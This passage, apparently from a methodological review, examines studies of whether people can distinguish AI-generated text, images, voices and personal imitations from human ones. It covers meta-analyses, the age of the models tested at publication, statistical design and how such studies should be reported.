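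People can also fail to spot a machine when they have been warned about it. All of the judges in Jones and Bergen's three-party test knew that exactly one witness was a machine, but they identified it correctly only 27% of the time when it was GPT-4.5 with the persona. A warning makes people look for clues, which helps only if they interpret the clues correctly.

### Passing for one particular person

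A generator that passes these tests resembles a human being, but not any particular one. Brunet separates this general human-likeness from fidelity to a known person, and argues that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse are such different judges that results from one are weak evidence about the others. The Individual Turing Test, a study by Wellyanto and colleagues, supports this. It used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages to generate replies in that person's style, and the replies were far more convincing to strangers than to acquaintances.

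Wellyanto and colleagues introduced a three-party test of this harder kind, the Personal Imitation Game. The judge chats with two people who use false names. One is the target, someone the judge knows, who behaves naturally. The other is an impersonator who also knows the target. After at most ten minutes, the judge says which one is the target. The researchers first had ten groups of three people who knew one another play, with each person taking every role. They then built an impersonator from a language model, instructions based on the clues those players had used, and ten years of one researcher's private messages.

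Twenty of that researcher's friends and colleagues took part in the experiment with the model. In 20 rounds, the model competed with the real researcher, and judges correctly chose the researcher in 13. In another 10 rounds, the model took the absent researcher's place against a friend who tried to impersonate the researcher, and judges took the model for the researcher in 7.

Neither result differs significantly from guessing (p = 0.26 for the 13 of 20 and p = 0.34 for the 7 of 10), as Wellyanto and colleagues say. With only 10 rounds, the model would have needed at least 9 wins for a statistically significant result. The 7 of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 89%, so the model may be a much better impersonator than the friends or a slightly worse one. The experiment would need nearly 50 rounds to have a good chance of detecting a true rate of 70% against the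 friends, and about 85 to detect a true rate of 65% against the real researcher.

The rules also took away some of the friends' advantage. To stop judges from asking, for example, what they had given the target for a birthday, the researchers gave each round a topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. In the games between people, they also disqualified anyone who asked unrelated personal questions. Judges had to rely on style and personality, which a large archive of messages captures well. A friend who received a suspicious message in ordinary life could ask a personal question. Conversations between friends also go on for years, and as of July 2026 Brunet knew of no published study in which judges had talked to a clone for even a few weeks.

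## Reviews that pool studies, and the delay before publication

When single experiments are too small to settle a question, researchers often combine them. A systematic review uses a stated search procedure to collect studies on the question, and a meta-analysis also calculates a weighted average of their results. Averaging removes much of the effect of chance in any one group of judges. But it also combines results from different generators, test items and instructions, and these differences can change a score far more than chance does.

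### Fifty-six papers on deepfakes

The meta-analysis *As good as chance* pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The researchers searched for papers in June and October 2024 and kept experiments that used high-quality deepfakes, which here include text and sound as well as pictures. The table shows the average accuracy for each medium with a 95% interval, the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well.

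| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38–83% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37–66% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 49–62% | 67 |

The researchers describe detection as "consistently at chance level" because every interval includes 50%. But the interval for audio also includes 80%. The eight audio results vary so much that they fit guessing and good detection about equally badly, so the average for audio is unknown. The overall interval is much narrower and only just reaches 50%, so the best estimate is that people do slightly better than guessing.

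The researchers also report an odds ratio of 0.64, which they convert to a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake (0.64 ÷ 1.64) and call worse than chance. If 39% is the share of fakes people caught, it is a hit rate, which has no fixed chance level. Together with an accuracy of 55.5%, it would mean that people recognised about 72% of the real items, for a d′ of about 0.3. They would then have a weak ability to tell real from fake and a tendency to answer "real". This calculation is rough because the two averages come from partly different sets of results.

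Training with feedback, AI assistance and caricatured versions of the fakes were associated with a higher average accuracy of 65% (interval 55–74%). Even this figure is a poor guide to how well people can detect any particular fake, because the pooled papers all predate the end of 2024 and used even older generators.

### Thirty studies from 2025 and 2026

Ramos tried to avoid old evidence by searching Scopus, a database of academic literature, only for publications from 2025 and 2026. The search found 22,541 records. Ramos screened the 1,200 most relevant and included 30 studies, with 3,537 judges in total. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 university English instructors judging translations into Arabic, to 100%, for the two poets in Holyoak's study. Ramos reasonably considered the studies too different to average, and concluded that people in general do not reliably beat chance.

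Filtering studies by publication date does not filter them by the generator used. The titles of some of the studies include the generator's name. Among these, Linde and colleagues tested GPT-4o's exam questions on medical imaging, and Jain tested surgical manuscripts by "ChatGPT-4". The table lists these studies with three from earlier sections.

| Study | AI items | Generator | Generator released | Study published |
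|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Faces | StyleGAN family | 2021 or earlier | 2026 |
| Jain | Surgical manuscripts | "ChatGPT-4" | 2023, if this means GPT-4 | March 2026 |
| Linde and colleagues | Exam questions | GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2026 |
| Högemann and colleagues | Landscapes, buildings, interiors | FLUX.1-dev and four others | August 2024 (FLUX.1-dev) | 2025 |
| Holyoak | One poem | GPT-5 | August 2025 | April 2026 |

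The review therefore combines faces from software that is at least five years old with a poem from a model less than a year old. It also leaves out any 2024 study of a generator newer than StyleGAN. The publication year can also be misleading. A paper by Stadler and colleagues on AI-written surgery abstracts counts as a 2025 study because it is in an April 2025 issue, but the journal's identifier for the article dates from June 2024. The study's title identifies the generator only as "ChatGPT".

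Papers posted after Ramos's search have the same problem. *Interrupting the Chain*, from August 2026, describes GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as "modern commercial LLMs" (large language models), though OpenAI released them in 2023 and May 2024 respectively. A reviewer who searched for 2026 papers would count this one among the most recent evidence.

### What 17 judges can show

Ramos calculated a 95% interval for each of 34 accuracy estimates, with four studies supplying two estimates each. Eight intervals lie entirely above 50% and one lies entirely below it. The other 25 include 50%, and Ramos treats them as part of a pattern of near-chance performance.

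The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than simpler ones in small samples. For a share correct p and a sample size n, its two ends are

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n).

Ramos set n to the number of judges. Vaccaro and colleagues had 17 members of medical school admissions committees judge application essays, and these readers were right 56% of the time. With p = 0.56 and n = 17, the interval runs from about 34% to 76%. On that calculation, the result is not enough to conclude that people are guessing, because it is also compatible with a true accuracy of 70%, which would be useful to an admissions office. Showing that accuracy is within five points of 50% takes about 385 independent answers.

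The formula also sets a threshold that is hard for small studies to reach. With n judges, the interval lies entirely above 50% only if accuracy exceeds 50% by more than 98/√n percentage points. That means about 74% accuracy with 17 judges and about 85% with eight. Ten of Ramos's 30 studies had 20 judges or fewer, so each needed at least 72%. With two judges, even a perfect score is not enough. Goodman and colleagues had two raters look for AI-written personal statements in applications to a physical therapy programme, and the raters were right 97% and 99% of the time. Wilson's formula gives an interval from about 33% to 100% for this study, which is not among Ramos's eight.

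The cause is the choice of n, which Ramos set to the number of judges. A judge who reads 50 essays gives 50 answers, and counting that judge as one observation makes sense only if the answers are all right or all wrong together. Ramos had little alternative, because most of the papers reported one pooled percentage without scores for each judge. Counting every answer as independent would be a worse mistake, because it would greatly overstate the amount of information. In Högemann and colleagues' experiment, 104 judges gave 5,200 answers, which carried about as much information as 197 independent ones.

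| Sample size used | 95% interval for Högemann and colleagues' 63.7% |
|---|---|
| 104 judges | 54–72% |
| 197 independent answers (the corrected figure) | 57–70% |
| 5,200 answers | 62–65% |

Ramos's method gives an interval that is somewhat too wide here and probably far too wide for a panel of two experts who read many documents.

Ramos also counted what the researchers said about their own results. In 17 studies they doubted that people could beat chance, and in six they said that people could. The 17 include Barrington and colleagues' experiment on cloned voices, although its listeners scored well enough for Ramos's own interval to lie above 50%. Researchers who write that people are "poorly equipped" to detect something may mean that 64% is too low to be safe, even if it is better than chance.

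Pooling can also hide the effect of instructions. In one of the studies with two estimates, Kober and colleagues had women talk with a partner who might be a person or an AI. Those who knew that the partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, and those who didn't know were right 52% of the time, so an average of the two figures would not describe either group.

### How old the models are at publication

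Several recent audits measure model age, the time between a generator's release and the publication of a study that tests it. They cover AI evaluations in general, mostly tests of how well language models perform tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. None separately examines studies of whether people can tell AI-generated content from human content.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) covers 40 papers that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026. Both reviews measured the delay from the release of the newest model that each paper tested, so their figures understate the age of the other models.

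| | Iacono | Gabashvili |
|---|---|---|
| Median model age, all publications | 281 days | 474 days |
| Journal articles | 395 days | 504.5 days |
| Preprints (papers posted before peer review) | 56 days | 218 days |
| Successor to a tested model already out | 35 of 40 | 91% |

Much of the gap between 281 and 474 days comes from the different mix of publications in each set. Preprints make up 35% of Iacono's set but only 8% of Gabashvili's. Iacono also picked papers for variety, with help from an AI model, and warns that the set cannot show how common anything is. Gabashvili's larger set leans towards medicine because many of its records come from earlier reviews of medical studies. Gabashvili also cites a separate analysis by Kim and colleagues of 5,343 medical papers, in which the median model age was 14.2 months.

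Faster peer review would remove only part of the delay. In the Gabashvili data, the newest model in a study was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. For 80.6% of the articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. Iacono describes a paper that came out three days after acceptance, but its newest model was still about 287 days old. Preprints can also cover old models, and three that appeared on one day in July 2026 had newest models between 455 and 722 days old.

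Recruiting people may slow a study down. Gabashvili found that models in evaluations with human assessors had a median age of 315 days when the paper first reached a journal or preprint server, compared with 261 days in automated evaluations. Only 60 papers clearly used human assessors, and the difference could be due to chance. In one study of whether people can tell AI voices from human ones, Lavan and colleagues generated the voices in October 2024 and published in September 2025.

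The median age in Gabashvili's set rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. Part of the early rise was unavoidable because the popular chatbots were still new in 2023, so no study published then could cover a two-year-old one. The share of publications that came out after a successor's release kept rising, from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026, because companies now replace models more often.

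Researchers also move on from newer models sooner than they did from older ones. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, and counted the papers that used a model as part of their method. Use of a typical model rises, peaks and falls. Models from 2019 peaked about four years after release, those from 2022 after two years and those from 2023 after a year and a half. With each later release year, the time to the peak was 27% shorter, and the lifespan (the period in which use stays above half its peak) was 23% shorter.

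These estimates leave out models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, which removes the longest-lived of the recent models and probably exaggerates the trend. Trišović reports that the trend persists after excluding the youngest models. If so, a constant publication delay matters more each year. The median journal article in Gabashvili's set appeared about 1.4 years after the release of its newest model, which is roughly when scientific use of a 2023 model peaks.

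None of this shows that the older results are wrong. A newer language model usually scores higher on reasoning tests than its predecessor, but a newer image generator may produce images that are easier to detect, as the GPT-5 portraits were. An old detection study can therefore overstate or understate how well people would do now.

### Dropping the model's name

A late result does little harm if readers know what it describes. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that they often leave this unclear. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and that only 18.4% of the papers with available full text state when the evaluation took place. Iacono uses an invented example to show the difference between a dated result and a general claim. It will always be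 true that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024, but "Large language models achieve 68%" is also a claim about models that did not exist at the time.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models were behind the best one available when they were tested. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year. For most papers, they had to estimate the testing date. Among the 746 scored papers that stated it, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates are often too late, or researchers who report dates also tend to choose newer models.

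The index measures ability at tasks such as mathematics and programming, so the gap cannot be converted into a hit rate. The evidence on wording applies more directly to detection studies, because "people cannot detect AI faces" leaves out the same information as "AI fails at diagnosis".

### Tracing claims in the International AI Safety Report

Policymakers often learn about these studies through summaries. The most prominent is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. It states that AI-generated content has become harder to distinguish from real content since the previous edition, in January 2025. As evidence, it cites figures of 77% for GPT-4o and 80% for cloned voices, and the general finding that people often do no better than chance.

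According to the main text, 77% of people misidentified text by GPT-4o as human-written after a five-minute conversation. The reference is a 2025 conference paper by Jones and Bergen and two co-authors, *People Cannot Distinguish GPT-4 from a Human in a Turing Test*. The attribution is correct, although the title names a different model. The researchers repeated their GPT-4 experiment with undergraduate judges, gave GPT-4o the same persona prompt, and found a pass rate of 77%. The 2024 preprint has the same title but does not include that result, because Jones and Bergen added GPT-4o later.

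The summary leaves out that the same undergraduates judged real people to be human 71% of the time. They tended to answer "human" for everyone, and if half their partners had been people and half GPT-4o, they would have been right about 47% of the time. That supports the claim that they could not pick out the AI, but it is only about 3 points worse than guessing, while the 77% figure alone suggests they were 27 points worse.

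The claim is even shorter in the box of key information at the start of the section: participants "misidentified AI-generated text as human-written 77% of the time". The box doesn't mention GPT-4o, the conversation or the persona, so someone who read only the box might apply the figure to news articles or student essays, which the experiment did not include. These details were left out even though Cameron Jones, the experiment's first author, was in the report's writing group and knew them well.

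The box also changes the meaning of the voice figure. In the main text, people took a clone for "the real speaker" in 80% of cases, which matches Barrington and colleagues' question of whether two clips came from the same person. In the box, listeners mistook AI voices "for real speakers" 80% of the time, which sounds as if they were asked whether a voice was real or artificial. Barrington's figure for that question was 39%.

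Bengio and colleagues cite two sources for the statement that people often do no better than chance. One is the journal version of the 56-paper meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, whose average of 55.5% is compatible with chance. The other is Barrington's study, in which listeners judging single voices scored 64%, clearly better than chance.

These studies also provide little evidence about what changed after January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Diel and colleagues finished searching in October 2024, and Barrington's paper came out in March 2025, so the clones it tested almost certainly date from 2024 or earlier. If the newest papers in the meta-analysis resembled the language-model studies of that year, with a median model age of about 16 months, their generators came from around June 2023 and were about 32 months old when the safety report appeared. AI content may well have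 become harder to distinguish, but showing this would require the same test on generators from before and after January 2025. The report cites newer evidence, Jones and Bergen's preprint on GPT-4.5, but for a claim about persuasion.

The section's oldest figure on how well people spot AI content comes from a study in which warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. The text calls it only "a study", so readers have to check the reference list to learn that Lewis and colleagues published it in 2022, before any of the video generators in Shykula and colleagues' 2026 test existed. A policymaker deciding in 2026 whether to require labels would need to know that the 21.6% accuracy was measured on videos from four years earlier.

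## Study designs that stay informative as generators improve

A study that tests one generator once leaves later readers with a percentage they can't adjust for newer generators or more practised judges. Researchers have already tried most of the remedies, though usually one at a time. Most of these require more test items and better records, and few require more judges.

### Several generators and a fixed set of old items

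If the same judges see items from several generators, mixed with the same real items and under the same instructions, differences in scores between generators must come from the AI items. Das compared older and newer generators this way, as did Guo and colleagues. But a comparison made at one moment can't show whether people are changing. That takes a second round, which usually has new judges and new images, so nobody can tell which of them changed the score.

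Researchers can solve much of this problem by keeping a fixed set of old test items, called anchor items, in every round. The table gives invented results for two rounds.

| | d′ in 2026 | d′ in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor images | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Images from the newest generator at the time | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without the anchors, the team would report that nothing had changed. The anchors show that people got better at spotting old images, so the newest generator in 2028 must be harder to spot than the newest one in 2026. It is harder by 0.3 if people's gains carried over fully to new images, which is doubtful because people may have learned clues that only old generators leave. Adding the 2026 generator's images to the anchors for 2028 gives a more recent reference point.

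Anchors and new items should appear in one mixture with the same real items, because Lavan and colleagues' listeners judged the same real voices differently depending on which fakes they heard alongside them. Anchors also stop being useful if the answers circulate. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), which found that training helped analysts tell real images from AI ones, displays all 47 real photographs and 50 AI images it used. Other teams can inspect or reuse the set, but future judges can also look it up. A team could publish half of its anchors and keep the rest private.

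*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* tested 19 later AI models as judges on portraits from Kim and Kim's experiment, a set frozen in July 2025, and compared their scores with the original human scores. The images had not changed, but the human scores date from 2025, and people may have improved since.

In studies of conversation, the anchor has to be a program that researchers can keep running, such as ELIZA or an open model like Llama 3.1. Jones and Bergen used both in more than one experiment.

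*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use a new but comparable set of items, often a larger one, in case the original result depended on quirks of the first set. Miller and colleagues' replication reused Nightingale and Farid's faces, so it could not show that other StyleGAN2 faces would get the same response. A repeated study needs the old items to measure the judges and fresh samples to measure each generator.

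Estimating a trend also requires many generators. Suppose d′ falls by 0.3 a year on average, but individual generators scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 0.5, a little less than the spread among the five that Högemann and colleagues tested. With five generators released evenly over three years, the 95% interval for the yearly change is about ±0.67, so a study could not distinguish the decline from no change, however many judges it recruited. Twenty generators narrow the interval to about ±0.26, which is barely enough to detect the decline.

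If researchers keep the protocol fixed, a prompt written for a 2024 model may work badly with a 2027 model. They could test each generator with both the original prompt, unchanged, and a new one written for that generator within a set number of hours. No team seems to have done this over several rounds.

### Outputs chosen by a written rule

A team can write down a rule for choosing outputs before generating any. For example, it might use the first image from each of 200 prompts and replace it only if the generator refuses. Kim and Kim came close to this by using whatever picture each system made from its own prompt. Such a rule prevents researchers from favouring more convincing images in one round than in another.

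Researchers who select which outputs to show should report how many they discarded, because choosing from a larger pool can lower d′ much more. Högemann and colleagues' data imply that images differ in how artificial they look by a standard deviation of very roughly 0.5 on the d′ scale. If someone could always pick the most convincing image, choosing the best of five would lower d′ by up to about 0.6, the best of ten by 0.8 and the best of a hundred by 1.25. Real researchers would lower it by less, since they can't predict perfectly which images will fool others. A reader who learns only that the images were "carefully selected" can't tell how much the selection lowered d′. Kamali and colleagues report making more than 3,000 images and keeping 450, which allows at least a rough estimate.

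A study that uses generated images without selecting the best ones understates what a patient forger can do. A team that selects images can also cover casual use, with little extra work, by keeping its discards and showing judges a random sample of them alongside the chosen images.

### Judges and items are both samples

Researchers normally treat their judges as a sample from a larger population and estimate how much the result might change with other judges. But they often average each judge's answers over all the images and analyse only the averages, so the resulting uncertainty interval doesn't account for how the result might change with other images.

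*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) repeats the classic example of this mistake. One experimenter draws some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them in a language task and finds that nouns score significantly higher. Another draws different words and finds the reverse, also significantly. Each result holds for the words tested, but at least one is wrong about nouns and verbs in general. The psychologist Herbert Clark named this error the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. An effect is fixed, in this sense, if the researchers' particular choice doesn't affect the general claim they want to make, and random if another draw might have given a different result.

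Psychologists who use photographs of people make the same error of ignoring variation between individual images, as Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). For example, suppose two AI image generators are equally hard to detect, with an average hit rate of 65% and a standard deviation of 20 points between images. If every judge sees the same five images from each generator, the average hit rates for the two sets will typically differ by about 13 points by chance.

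If the team has 100 judges and treats only the judges, not the images, as a sample, it will find a "significant" difference about 68% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test. With 1,000 judges, the figure rises to about 89%. Adding judges makes the problem worse because it gives a more precise estimate of a difference that is specific to those ten images.

The remedy is a model that includes both sources of variation. For single-item judgments, it can take this form:

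z(probability of answering "AI") = a + d′ × (1 if the item is AI, 0 if it is real) + judge effect + item effect.

The judge effect is how readily a judge answers "AI", and the item effect is how readily judges give that answer for a particular item. The software estimates how much each effect varies and widens the interval for d′ accordingly. A fuller version also lets d′ differ between judges. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a few lines of code for such a model. It also advises comparing results item by item when the same items recur across conditions, since this removes the effect of differences in item difficulty. Including anchor items makes this comparison possible.

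Adding participants cannot make up for a shortage of items. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) analyze a design in which every participant sees both conditions but each item belongs to only one. A comparison of two generators has this form. Their formula gives the highest power (the chance of detecting a real difference) that a given number of items allows, even with unlimited participants. The table applies this formula to a difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists call a medium effect.

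| Images in total, from both generators | Images account for 10% of the variation | Images account for 30% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46% | 20% |
| 32 | 99% | 70% |

In Högemann and colleagues' experiment, differences between images accounted for about 24% of the variation, and any two generators together supplied only ten images. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 items.

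A study can stay informative for longer if it shows different images to different people. If 30 judges give 15 answers each, a study needs 15 images when everyone sees the same ones, 45 when three groups of ten see separate sets, and 450 when nobody shares an image. Each judge does the same amount of work in all three versions. The main difficulty with using 450 images is probably finding enough matching real photographs of known origin, since generating the AI images is easy.

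Researchers can also gain statistical power by making the items more alike, for example by editing out facial hair or allowing only plain backgrounds. Judd and colleagues point out that this narrows the conclusion to items prepared in the same way.

If a study draws a conclusion about "AI images" in general, its generators are a sample too, and a poor one, because researchers pick a few familiar products. In Kim and Kim's *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, participants caught 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.9% of the Imagen 3 ones. Two products are too few to show how much generators vary, so it is safer to report their results separately and claim nothing about other generators.

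### Baselines

A score of 55% might mean that the fakes are excellent, that the judges were not paying attention, or that the task was impossible for anyone. Baselines help distinguish these explanations.

The easiest check to add is a weak old system. If judges can't pick out the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, something is wrong with the test or the judges, and their failure to pick out a modern model means little. In image studies, crude fakes from an early generator show whether judges are paying attention. Studies should use only a few of these fakes and keep them the same in every round, because obvious fakes can change how people judge everything else.

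Comparing a machine with human impostors matters most when the machine imitates a particular person or style. A clone that fools half of someone's friends is remarkable only if human mimics fool far fewer. Recruiting impostors who know the target takes time, which is why Wellyanto and colleagues ran only ten rounds of that comparison.

Experienced judges show whether the items still contain usable clues. Russell's five readers recognised articles that inexperienced readers could hardly tell from human ones, so a study with only inexperienced readers would have missed much of the evidence in the text. For faces, super-recognisers could serve the same purpose. Such panels are small and expensive, and their members need to be tested on different items from the ones used to select them, or luck in the selection round will inflate their scores. Their experience also goes out of date, so someone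 who learned to recognise 2024 prose may be overconfident about 2026 prose, as Russell's Annotator 3 was about o1-pro.

### When judges are already at chance

Accuracy stops being a useful measure as it approaches 50%, because generators can then keep improving for years without visibly changing it. A judge without response bias is right 54% of the time on single items when d′, the judge's sensitivity to the difference, is 0.2, and 52% of the time when it is 0.1. Halving d′ therefore lowers accuracy by only two points, and a study would need nearly 10,000 independent answers about each generator to detect that change reliably.

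One remedy is to give judges several items from the same source. Suppose a judge sees n images from an AI and n from a camera, and must say which set is which. Adding up the impressions from each set multiplies the average difference between AI and camera images by n, but random variation partly cancels, so the spread grows only by a factor of √n. Sensitivity therefore grows by a factor of √n, and the judge is right with probability Φ(d′ × √n / √2), where d′ is the sensitivity for a single image and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

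With d′ of 0.2 per image, a judge choosing between one image from each source is right about 56% of the time. With 25 images from each source, d′ for the set is 0.2 × √25 = 1.0, and the judge is right about 76% of the time.

| d′ per image | One image from each source | 25 from each | 100 from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 76% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 64% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 57% | 64% |

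The top two rows differ by 3 points with single images and by 12 points with sets of 25, so tests with the larger sets can detect progress that is hard to see with single images.

These figures assume that the impressions are independent and that an ideal judge weighs them all equally. If the random parts of the impressions have a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because all the pictures show the same room, the 76% falls to about 65%, and no number of further images would raise it much beyond 67%. People may also fix on one striking picture and ignore the other 24. Nobody seems to have measured how well people combine their impressions of several AI images, so the first experiment would have to compare real judges' results with the formula's predictions.

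Pooling also changes the question from whether someone can recognise a single AI-generated picture to whether they can recognise an account that posts many. Moderators, editors with a stack of submissions and people checking a dating profile often need to answer the second question. Asking many people about the same picture is no substitute for pooling, because it averages out the judges' errors but doesn't remove the effect of whatever makes that picture look real.

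Researchers can also measure the shortest viewing time at which judges reach a set accuracy, such as 75%. For Kamali and colleagues' images, that time was between one and five seconds, and it would be longer for a generator whose images are harder to detect. This measure stops working when more viewing time no longer improves accuracy, as happened with their real photographs after about five seconds.

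Measuring how much text readers need probably leaves more room to track improving generators than measuring their accuracy on short passages. Suppose each 100 words gave a reader independent evidence worth a d′ of 0.2, so that d′ grew with the square root of length. The reader would need about 2,500 words to reach a d′ of 1. A new model that halved the d′ of each passage would raise this to about 10,000 words, while accuracy on a single 100-word passage would fall only from 54% to 52%. Real texts will not follow the square-root rule exactly, since a model that overuses a phrase tends to do so throughout. Jones and Bergen extended their chats from five minutes to fifteen, but two lengths are too few to show how much time judges need.

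### Evidence that people cannot tell

The small studies in Ramos's review showed that an accuracy that does not differ significantly from 50% is weak evidence that people cannot tell AI from real. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that accuracy is within a chosen margin of 50%.

Before seeing any data, the team decides how large a departure from 50% it would consider unimportant. If it chooses five points, it runs one test of whether accuracy is above 45% and another of whether accuracy is below 55%, and claims equivalence only if both succeed. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between 45% and 55%.

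In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 users completed 233 sessions of 20 images and were right 54% of the time. If all 4,660 answers were independent, the 90% interval would be about 52.8% to 55.2%. That excludes 50% and extends just past the 55% limit, which supports a small ability to tell the images apart. But many users judged the same images. If the 120 cases were 120 images that varied in difficulty as much as Högemann and colleagues' did, the answers carry only about as much information as 460 independent ones. The interval would then be about 50% to 58%, which is compatible with both guessing and a modest skill.

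A study whose judges are guessing needs about 860 independent answers for an 80% chance of passing the five-point test. (The 385 answers mentioned in connection with Ramos's review are enough only if the sample lands on 50%.) With images as variable as Högemann and colleagues', that means more than 200 images, however many judges take part. The need for such large samples may be one reason equivalence tests seem to be rare in discrimination studies.

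Researchers also need to justify the margin they choose. An accuracy of 55% on single images corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25, and an ideal judge with that sensitivity could tell a set of 25 AI images from a set of 25 real ones about 81% of the time. Passing the test therefore shows only that people are close to guessing when they judge one image at a time.

### Whether a result at chance is permanent

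Unlike other findings, a finding that people perform at chance might seem safe from going out of date, because if generators only improve, the people they fool now will still be fooled later.

A forger can keep using an old generator that fools ordinary judges, and no company can withdraw software that anyone can download, such as StyleGAN2. If a generator's images followed exactly the same patterns as real photographs, with every feature equally common in both, no amount of training or time would help people tell them apart.

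But untrained judges can be at chance long before a generator reaches that limit. Miller and colleagues' judges scored below 50% on StyleGAN2 faces, yet everyone Dawel and colleagues trained got better at spotting StyleGAN faces. The faces had not changed between the two experiments, so the older result describes only what people can do without training.

The assumption that generators only improve is also doubtful, as GPT-5's portraits showed. TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* reports complaints on Reddit that Google's Nano Banana 2 had got worse. Such complaints are weak evidence, but companies change their products for reasons other than realism, including cost and speed.

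Since 2020, someone who wants to fool untrained people with a single AI-generated face has had the means to do so, and will keep them as long as the software circulates and most people remain untrained. This case for permanence does not extend to next year's most popular product, to trained judges, or to people who can see 25 pictures from one account. Even the claim about single faces needs an occasional check with the same faces and new judges, because the public may pick up some of what Dawel and colleagues taught.

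### Versions, dates and the wording of claims

These designs help readers only if they can find out what a study tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist for papers that evaluate language models, which has 13 items in version 1.2. The minimum they ask papers to report, the "Core 3", is the exact model version, whether the paper's claims are about the best available models or only a particular tier, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. They estimate that most papers could report these in about two sentences.

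A different reporting minimum makes more sense for discrimination studies, because an image or voice generator may have no reasoning mode to report, while the evaluation date is always relevant and often missing. Gringras and Salahshoor's separate specification for journals requires the model version and the evaluation date instead of the Core 3, and they acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules.

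The checklist also has gaps for detection studies, because its designers were thinking of tests of AI ability. The table lists what a later reader of a discrimination study needs to know.

| Detail to report | VERSIO-AI item |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the generator | 1 |
| Company and means of access | 2 |
| When the team generated the items | 3 |
| When the judges saw them | None |
| Prompts | 11 |
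| Settings and number of outputs per prompt | 12 |
| Rule for discarding outputs, and how many went | None |
| Source and selection of the real items | None |
| Who the judges were, what training they had and what they were told | None |
| Whether the conclusion fits the evidence | 13 |

Studies need to give both the date the items were made and the date judges saw them, because judges change as well as generators and months can pass between the two. VERSIO-AI is still a proposal. Gringras and Salahshoor opened it for comment and plan to repeat their audit in 2028, so it is not yet known whether such a checklist changes what researchers write.

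Even a complete record of dates doesn't show how much of a study still holds. Iacono separates model age from claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion still has support after models and products have changed. Claims in the same paper can go out of date at different speeds. A hit rate for a named generator stops describing the current product as soon as the company replaces that generator. The finding that people take good proportions as a sign of a real face may outlast several generators, and the finding that people with strong object recognition do better at detection may last even longer. Iacono ranks claims about language models in a similar way, placing scores and rankings as the most sensitive to model changes and effects on people and institutions as usually the least, but stresses that nobody has validated this order.

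Iacono also recommends rerunning a small subset of cases on a successor model when a claim is both important and likely to change, and publishing the result as a dated addition that leaves the original analysis intact. The subset should include borderline and difficult cases. In a discrimination study, such a check can detect only large shifts. If it compares 20 new images with 20 old ones, and hit rates vary between images by 20 points, it can reliably detect only changes of about 18 points or more, however many judges take part. It would catch a jump as large as the one from StyleGAN2 to GPT-5 faces, but would miss a drift of five points a year. Iacono leaves the question of whether small reruns predict the results of full ones to later research.

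Wording is easy to fix. Iacono suggests the pattern "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C". Pavão's title would become something like "Volunteers in 2025 were right 54% of the time about difficult portraits, half of them selected Midjourney v7 images". PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025), a news report of Gray and colleagues' experiment, could have named StyleGAN3 and its release year, 2021, in the headline or the first line. Such sentences are clumsier, and editors will resist them. Kim and Kim do this more gracefully, writing that "detection is not a fixed property of either generators or observers" and presenting their results as what people could detect at the time of the experiment.
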